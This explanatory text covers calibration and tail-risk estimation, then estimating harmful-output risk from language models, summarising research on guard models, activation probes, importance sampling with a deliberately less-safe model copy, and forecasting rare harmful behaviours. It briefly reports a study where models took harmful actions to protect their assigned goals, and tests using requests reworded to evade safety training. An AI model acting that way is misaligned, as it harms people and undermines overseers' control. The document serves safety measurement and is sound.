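Some researchers in AI safety and machine learning train models on their worst errors. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share $s$ of cases, such as the worst 5%. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, examine what this does to calibration. In their argument, the CVaR is

$$\text{CVaR} = \mathbb{E}[\ell] + (1-s)\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{worst}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{rest}]\bigr),$$

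where $\ell$ is the loss of a case. They split each loss into a calibration part and a part that reflects how informative the predictions are, and conclude that training on CVaR improves both among the worst cases at the expense of the rest.

For rare harms, training on the worst losses can greatly worsen calibration. Suppose an analyst trains a model on the warning sign with squared error and $s = 5\%$. The worst 5,000 losses include all 1,590 events without the sign, because the model gave them low predictions, as well as the 1,000 cases with the sign and 2,410 non-events without it. Of these 4,000 cases without the sign, 1,590 have the outcome, so the best prediction for them is 40%. The model then predicts 45% with the sign and 40% without it, although the true frequency without it is 1.6%.

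Emphasizing the cases with the worst losses in training leads to the forecaster's dilemma again. A case's loss depends on its outcome, so the cases with the worst losses are mostly those where the harm happened. As with scoring, the analyst should choose which cases to emphasize using information available before the outcome.

Verma and colleagues report a more favourable result for a simulated disease. Training on CVaR lowered the ECE from 6.4% to 3.7% overall and from 21.1% to 7.5% among people with the disease. But 20% of their population had the disease, and they trained on the worst 70% of losses, which emphasises high losses much less than training on the worst 5%. The improvement among people with the disease is also weak evidence, because a model that predicted 100% for everybody would have an ECE of zero in that group.

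### Extremal quantile regression

When harm varies in severity, the most extreme level of interest may lie beyond anything in the training data. Quantile regression predicts the level that an outcome stays below with a given probability. For example, a river's daily flow exceeds its 0.9999 quantile on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Two years of data is too little to estimate this quantile with ordinary quantile regression, which gives a value close to its estimate of the flow exceeded on one day in 1,000.

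Extremal quantile regression extrapolates instead. It fits ordinary quantile regression at several high levels where data still exist, measures how quickly the estimates rise, and continues that pattern:

$$\hat Q(\tau) = \left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\gamma} \hat Q(\tau_0).$$

Here $\tau_0$ is a level with enough data, $\tau$ is the more extreme target level, and $\gamma$ is now the heaviness of the tail. Going from $\tau_0 = 0.97$ to $\tau = 0.9999$ multiplies the estimate by $300^{0.2} \approx 3.1$ if $\gamma = 0.2$ and by 5.5 if $\gamma = 0.3$, so a small error in $\gamma$ changes the estimate a lot.

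Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2023), in *Hydrological post-processing for predicting extreme quantiles*, compared conventional and extremal quantile regression for predicting streamflow in 180 river basins in the United States. They fitted both methods to two years of data and predicted the following two. The two methods gave about equal estimates at the 0.97 level, but at 0.9999 the extremal method's estimates were 1.5 to 2 times higher on average.

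Higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Tyralis and Papacharalampous argue that scoring the forecasts could wrongly favour the ordinary method, because scores can't reliably distinguish between tails. Each basin had only 731 test days, in which flows would exceed a correct 0.9999 quantile 0.07 times on average. Counting exceedances across all 180 basins would be a partial check, since correct estimates imply about 13, though one storm can affect several basins. The method rests mainly on the assumption that river flows have heavy tails, which earlier research found in most basins in the country. Extrapolation can estimate how bad the worst days may be, but it doesn't identify which days will be bad any better than the underlying forecast does.

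### A second test for unflagged cases

In the example population, 300 cases have a true risk of 60% but no warning sign. Finding them requires new information, for example from another test, a question or a review of the file.

If a second test, given to all 99,000 unflagged cases, detects 200 of the 300, its value depends on how many of the other 98,700 it also flags.

| Share of the other 98,700 flagged | Cases flagged by the test | Events among them | Risk in the flagged group |
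|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 299 | 121 | 41% |
| 0.21% | 410 | 123 | 30% |
| 1% | 1,187 | 134 | 11% |

At a 30% threshold, the programme should act on the first group but not on the last. Because dangerous cases are so rare, even a test that wrongly flags only 1% of people will flag mostly safe people. At the 30% threshold, acting on all 1,187 would reduce the net benefit by 317 per 100,000 cases, but at 10% it would still be slightly worthwhile.

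A small pilot can help rule out a poor test before anyone collects outcomes. Among 1,000 unflagged people, the test would flag about 3 if its false-positive rate were 0.1% and about 12 if it were 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.21% would take a much larger pilot.

If the test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, adding its result to Model A reduces the squared error for the 60% cases from 0.118 to 0.057, and the model remains calibrated. Net benefit at a 30% threshold rises from 214 to 260 per 100,000. This gain requires 99,000 tests, or about 2,200 for each added unit of net benefit, so the test is worthwhile only if its cost and inconvenience are less than about 1/2,200 of the harm of a miss.

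Testing the 1,000 cases that Model A already flags may be a better use of money. A perfect test would separate the 700 cases at 60% risk from the 300 at 10%. Sparing those 300 an intervention would raise the net benefit from 214 to 300 with only 1,000 tests. An imperfect test may change no decisions. If it detects two-thirds of the 700, the cases that test negative still have a 32% risk, which is above the threshold, so the programme would act on them anyway. The test has to detect more than 71% of the 700 before a negative result justifies withholding the intervention at this threshold. Neither test would find the 300 unflagged cases.

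The streamflow study also updated its models every six hours with the latest measured flow. Unlike the Type-II penalty, these updates improved average accuracy at all 46 locations over almost all forecast periods. Combining the updates with the penalty improved three-day forecasts by more than 20% in 9 of 11 regions. For the highest flows, most of the improvement in the first day or so came from the measurements, and the penalised rainfall forecasts added more after that. But at two locations where the model got the timing of floods wrong, the updates made forecasts of high flows worse for up to a few days.

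More data can also reduce the average error without reducing it on the highest-risk cases. When Jozaghi and colleagues added satellite estimates to the radar data for September 2015, the typical error fell by 4%, but the combined estimate was worse than radar alone for hours with more than 7 mm of rain. This could be partly because estimates usually fall short on hours selected for heavy rain, and blending two sources tends to make estimates less extreme. Either way, an analyst who adds a new input should check its effect on the flagged group as well as on the average.

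### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists the remedies beside the causes diagnosed earlier. It also includes balanced training data, which makes predictions too high instead of too low.

| Cause | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A new test, question or record | Many tests for each dangerous case found, and the false-positive rate must be very low |
| Too strong a regularisation penalty | Weaken it and refit, or use logistic recalibration | Refitting can bring back overfitting |
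| Too simple a model | Add combined or curved terms; otherwise train on a score that emphasises high thresholds | The weighted score moves errors to ordinary cases |
| Too few extreme cases | Collect more cases with extreme inputs; for harms that come in degrees, extrapolate the tail | Extrapolation relies on an assumption that is hard to check |
| Averaging several models | Recalibrate the average, or train one model on all the inputs | One model needs a dataset that contains every input |
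| Changed event rate | Intercept update | Wrong if the odds have not changed equally for everyone |
| Balanced training data | Divide the odds by the class weight; after SMOTE, recalibrate on held-out cases | Data lost through undersampling stay lost |
| Undercounted outcomes | Trace missing events and correct the records before refitting | Retraining on the same records repeats the error |
| Treatment of flagged people | Estimate the untreated risk from a random group without scores | Some high-risk people go without the intervention |

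## Estimating the risk of harmful output from language models

A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, and its answers vary because it builds each one by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another at random. The share of answers that are harmful directly estimates the prompt's true risk. A patient's month after discharge happens only once, so the remedies described so far did not require knowing a case's true risk.

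### The true risk of a prompt

For a prompt $x$ and a random answer $o$, the true risk is

$$q(x) = P\bigl(J(x, o) = 1\bigr),$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The judge is usually another language model. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the same quantity for answers up to a fixed length. It points out that two models can refuse the same request in the one answer that a tester reads and still give very different probabilities to harmful answers.

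Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much risk a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first generated an answer by always choosing the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random answers.

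| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may be too high because judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of prompts whose answers are all safe. The column is still good evidence that the models' risks differ, since the same judge scored all five.

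### How many runs an estimate needs

If the true risk is $q$, an estimate from $m$ independent runs has an expected squared error of $q(1-q)/m$. With 16 runs, this is at most $0.25/16 \approx 0.016$, when the true risk is 50% and the typical error is 12.5 percentage points. Rare harms have smaller absolute errors but much larger errors relative to the true risk. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate a risk to within half its value with 95% confidence.

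| True risk | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10 |
| 10% | 140 |
| 1% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 |

Sixteen harmless answers in a row are weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because a prompt with a 17% chance of a harmful answer each time would still produce such a run about 5% of the time.

If a developer picks prompts for their high estimated risks, those estimates will be too high on average, as with the noisy references for the error plot. If 1,000 prompts all have a true risk of 10% and the developer runs each one 16 times, about 17 will have estimated risks of 31% or higher.

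The analyst can subtract the sampling noise from a predictor's measured squared error. If $\hat q$ is the share of harmful answers in $m$ runs of a prompt and $q$ is the prompt's true risk, then $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(m-1)$ has expected value $q(1-q)/m$. Subtracting its average over all prompts therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error against $q$.

Sometimes the developer can avoid most of the sampling, because a model computes the probability of each possible next token before drawing one. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies situations in which a model chooses between a harmful action and a harmless one. The model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after stating the harmful choice and 3.4% of the time after stating the harmless one. If $w$ is the probability the model assigns to stating the harmful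 choice, the risk is about $0.981w + 0.034(1-w)$. Predictions based on $w$ closely matched the rates of harmful action in 30 sampled responses per situation. This method works when one early choice settles the outcome, which is less likely in a long answer that can turn harmful at any point.

### ProbGuard

Developers can't run every user's prompt hundreds of times, so they train guard models to predict the risk of a harmful answer. Most guards label a finished text as safe or unsafe. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict, from the first few tokens of an answer, the probability that the rest will be unsafe. Its inputs are the prompt and, at each step, the 50 most likely candidate tokens with their probabilities.

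The training target for each partial answer is the share of 16 sampled continuations, each up to 512 tokens long, that the judge, CalibEval, marked unsafe. Noise in these targets averages out over many training examples and so doesn't bias the guard, but it does affect the evaluation, which uses the same kind of target in place of the true risk.

ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an ECE of 0.0249 after ten tokens on 1,000 prompts from the PKU safety dataset, with Qwen3-8B writing the answers. The best of the 13 other methods scored 0.1151 and 0.0979. Over three datasets and three models, Huang and colleagues report an average Brier score 79.6% lower than the best alternative's and an average ECE 71.9% lower. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations and the best ECE in eight. Part of its lead comes from the task, since many of the other guards were trained to label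 text, not to predict how a particular model would continue.

These Brier scores compare the prediction with the sampled share, so they exclude most of the randomness of a single outcome. They still include the noise from sampling only 16 continuations, in addition to the squared error against the true risk $q$. Another experiment in the paper, which compared smaller samples with 128 continuations, allows a rough estimate of that noise. With 16 continuations, the typical difference was 7.1 percentage points, and 3.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions changed. If the smaller samples were subsets of the 128, the differences at all sample sizes fit an average $q(1-q)$ of about 0.09. Sampling noise would then add about 0.0055, or two-fifths of ProbGuard's score of 0.0141 on this dataset, so the guard is probably more accurate than its score suggests.

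The paper's results, however, are averages over all levels of risk, so they show little about the riskiest prompts. If ProbGuard underestimated the risk of 20 of the 1,000 prompts by 50 percentage points each, those errors would add only 0.005 to the Brier score and 0.01 to the ECE, and both totals could still be as low as the reported ones. The sampled targets could be used to draw the error plot as well as the calibration curve, with the runs split in half as described earlier.

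More runs can't correct the judge's mistakes. Against the PKU dataset's labels, CalibEval caught 94.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If these rates applied equally to every prompt, a prompt with true risk $q$ would have an expected target of $0.944q + 0.058(1-q)$. A true risk of 60% would barely change, to 59%, but a true risk of 1% would become 6.7% and a risk of zero would become 5.8%. Repeated sampling with this judge therefore can't separate a fairly safe prompt from a perfectly safe one. The labels may also be wrong. GPT-5 and two other large models flagged 39% to 49% of the answers labelled safe, so they either apply a much stricter definition of harm or detected harms that the labels omit.

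Huang and colleagues also used the guard to stop answers after ten tokens. On two sets of 100 harmful requests, written in six ways to get around the model's safety training, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 54% and 38% to under 1%. The test included only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many harmless answers the guard would interrupt. They chose the cutoff that maximised F1, a common accuracy measure, on validation data. A developer who knows how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm should use that ratio to set the cutoff instead, or use one of the guaranteed thresholds described earlier.

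Counting a guard's worst errors separately can make them visible. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an overconfident error rate, the share of examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in the paper's comparison but had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) and overconfident error rate than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard. For screening, it would help to split the overconfident error rate into misses, where unsafe text has a predicted risk below 10%, and false alarms, where safe text has a predicted risk above 90%.

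### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Repeated sampling helps only when the harm depends on what the model happens to write. It does not help to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, because that depends on the conversation, which is the same on every run.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify conversations where the stakes are high. A probe is a very small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as inputs. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

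The probes' calibration curves lay mostly above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes. However, the researchers measured this against GPT-4o's judgement, without records of actual harm. In their manual checks, people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with each other. But GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so any mistake the probes learned from it would count as correct in the test.

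The test sets were also unlike real traffic. The researchers dropped conversations that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 out of 10 for stakes, then balanced each set so that half of the remaining conversations were high-stakes. Suppose that 45% of the conversations the probe scores at 30% in such a set are high-stakes. If only 5% of real conversations are high-stakes, and the scores within each group are distributed as they were in the test, that share falls to about 4%. A probe that underestimates risk in the test would then greatly overestimate it in use. The published curves therefore don't show whether to raise or lower the probe's scores, and the developer needs labels for a sample of real conversations.

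The ranking results are easier to apply to other populations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. In 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of the high-stakes ones and 990 others. That is good enough for a first filter that uses little compute. McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe this way, with a model that needs more compute checking the cases the probe is least certain about.

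### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Some harmful outputs are so rare that thousands of runs may not produce one, but they still matter when millions of people use a model. If each of a million daily queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model gives one such answer a day on average, and there is a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that behaviour nobody saw during development can become prominent after release.

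Importance sampling estimates such risks by drawing answers from a different model that produces the harm more often, then giving each answer less weight. Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the model, made less safe on purpose. If the original gives an answer the probability $P(o \mid x)$ and the copy gives it $\tilde P(o \mid x)$, the estimate from $m$ answers drawn from the copy is

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{P(o_i \mid x)}{\tilde P(o_i \mid x)}\, J(x, o_i).$$

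Suppose a prompt's true risk is 0.01% and the copy gives harmful answers half of the time. In the ideal case, the copy makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, so each one gets a weight of 0.0002. Then 500 answers from the copy give an estimate with a typical error of about 4.5% of the true risk. Direct sampling would need 5 million answers for the same precision.

Real copies don't change all answers by the same factor, so the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues' estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. To keep the factors from varying too much, they mix the copy with the original model and can switch back to the original after the first tokens. They choose the mixture using a tenth of the prompts.

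The estimate is unbiased, but it can still be too low almost every time. Suppose that half of the 0.01% risk comes from a kind of answer that the copy gives only once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 500 misses this kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.005%, half the true value. The other 0.5% of the time, one answer with a large weight makes the estimate about 100 times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the procedure once will usually get a low estimate and have no sign that anything is missing.

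Direct sampling can confirm the method's estimates only for risks down to about one in 10,000. The paper also reports risks as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, at which a harmful output would appear about once in 200 billion direct samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on a fallible judge.

The method made it practical to test how much wording matters. Another language model rewrote each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated risk was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ in the original wording and 0.15% in the worst rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but in direct sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer samples. The true risk of one exact prompt can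 therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the underlying request, so a safety test should average over many wordings.

### Scoring estimates of very small risks

Squared error is a bad way to compare methods at this scale. If the true risk is one in a million, an estimate that is ten times too high has 100 times the squared error of one that is ten times too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that can reverse this. When the true risk is $q$, an estimate of $p$ has a penalty of

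$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The weight on the thresholds $t$ works like the weight in the threshold-weighted scores and is concentrated near zero. With $\alpha = 0$, the score is half the squared error. Ignoring the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, the score at $\alpha = 1.5$ penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. At $\alpha = 2$, an estimate ten times too low is penalized almost five times as much as one ten times too high. The score is proper at every setting, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when a method returns exactly zero, as importance sampling often does for the rarest events.

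Which method performs best depends on $\alpha$. Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a model pick a particular token, using tiny models with one, two or four layers. These events had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and were not harmful in themselves. Parulekar and Liu's new method had the smaller bias and usually performed best when underestimates and overestimates carried similar penalties. An older method, which tends to overestimate, could perform better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger.

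An older goal is to use a network's inner workings to estimate its risk without finding a bad input. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1%. If the features were independent, the probability would be $10^{-40}$, which is too small for any sampling to measure. The independence assumption is the weak point, because dangerous features may well occur together. The center's methods had not beaten importance sampling when it published the post in 2024.

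### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

Importance sampling estimates the risk of a prompt the tester already has. After release, users will write far more prompts than any test contains, and the most dangerous will probably be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how much riskier they will be.

They convert each prompt's risk $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with the risk. In many cases, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a score is close to a straight line for the highest scores:

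$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b.$$

The analyst fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad \text{and the risk is} \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a risk above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.1%. The scores for these two risks are −2.22 and −1.93. The line through the two points has $a = -8.0$ and $b = -22.4$, and it gives the following forecasts.

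| One prompt in | Has a risk above | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | observed |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | observed |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the magnitude of the exponent by a quarter, so $10^{-4}$ becomes $10^{-3}$ and then $10^{-2.25}$.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and compared the results with those of a log-normal fit, a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all of the scores. The log-normal fit underestimated the highest risk in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the method. It does worse because it depends mostly on ordinary prompts, much as logistic recalibration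 depends mostly on ordinary predictions.

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest risk 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts are usually informative but occasionally useless, and they come without intervals that would help identify the useless ones.

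Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate exactly. In a smaller test, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counted those with useful instructions. The highest risks still roughly followed a line, and in three-quarters of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. This version has the selection problem described above, because the ten highest estimates include some prompts that ranked that high only by chance. Estimating the risk of those ten prompts again from new answers would reduce the problem.

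The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Users who adapt their requests to what the model refuses break that assumption. Angell and colleagues similarly used their own risk estimates to predict the highest risk among prompts outside the test, and the predictions matched well. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the prompts outside the test were rewordings of requests that the test also contained.

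### When a kind of failure is missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the line tends to overpredict. The highest of 1,000 test scores is plotted as a one-in-1,001 event. Its true rarity varies from test to test, averaging about one in 1,780 on the log scale. Because the plot shows the score as less rare than it is on average, risk seems to rise too fast with rarity, and the extended line ends up too high. This error occurs for every model. A different plotting rule can remove the average error but not the random variation between tests.

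Two other errors depend on the model. The true relation may be curved rather than linear, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The more dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind with a 60% risk. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts might be the 2.1% in the table, even though about ten of those prompts would have a 60% risk. The line describes the common prompts correctly but misses the rare, dangerous ones, just as Model A's predictions are right on average but miss the 300 dangerous cases without a warning sign.

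This also happens with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underpredicted the highest risks for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. So developers can't rely on the overprediction that Jones and colleagues found as a safety margin.

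### Training for predictable failures

If common prompts carry no information about the rare kind, no forecasting formula can fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead, so that its highest risks follow the line. Each training step has four parts:

1. Split a large set of prompts at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the small set.
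3. Measure how far the highest scores in the large set are from the line.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that error, but only through changes that would lower a prompt's risk.

Without the restriction in the last step, the model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

The main test with a language model was a game in which the model must never reveal a password. Training with the new method reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. Training the model directly to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the error by less than a factor of 6. The new method lowered the highest risks about as much as direct training did, and it changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much.

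In a second test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance did about as well. Correcting the forecast afterwards raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error for Qwen3-0.6B by a median factor of 3.3. The researchers had set up the password and grid tests so that the original forecast would usually fail, which left more room for improvement.

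The training prompts in those two tests included the rare, dangerous kind, though the small sets usually did not. The results therefore show that a model can learn to fail predictably on a kind of prompt its developers have already collected. They are not evidence about kinds nobody has thought to include, which developers still have to look for.
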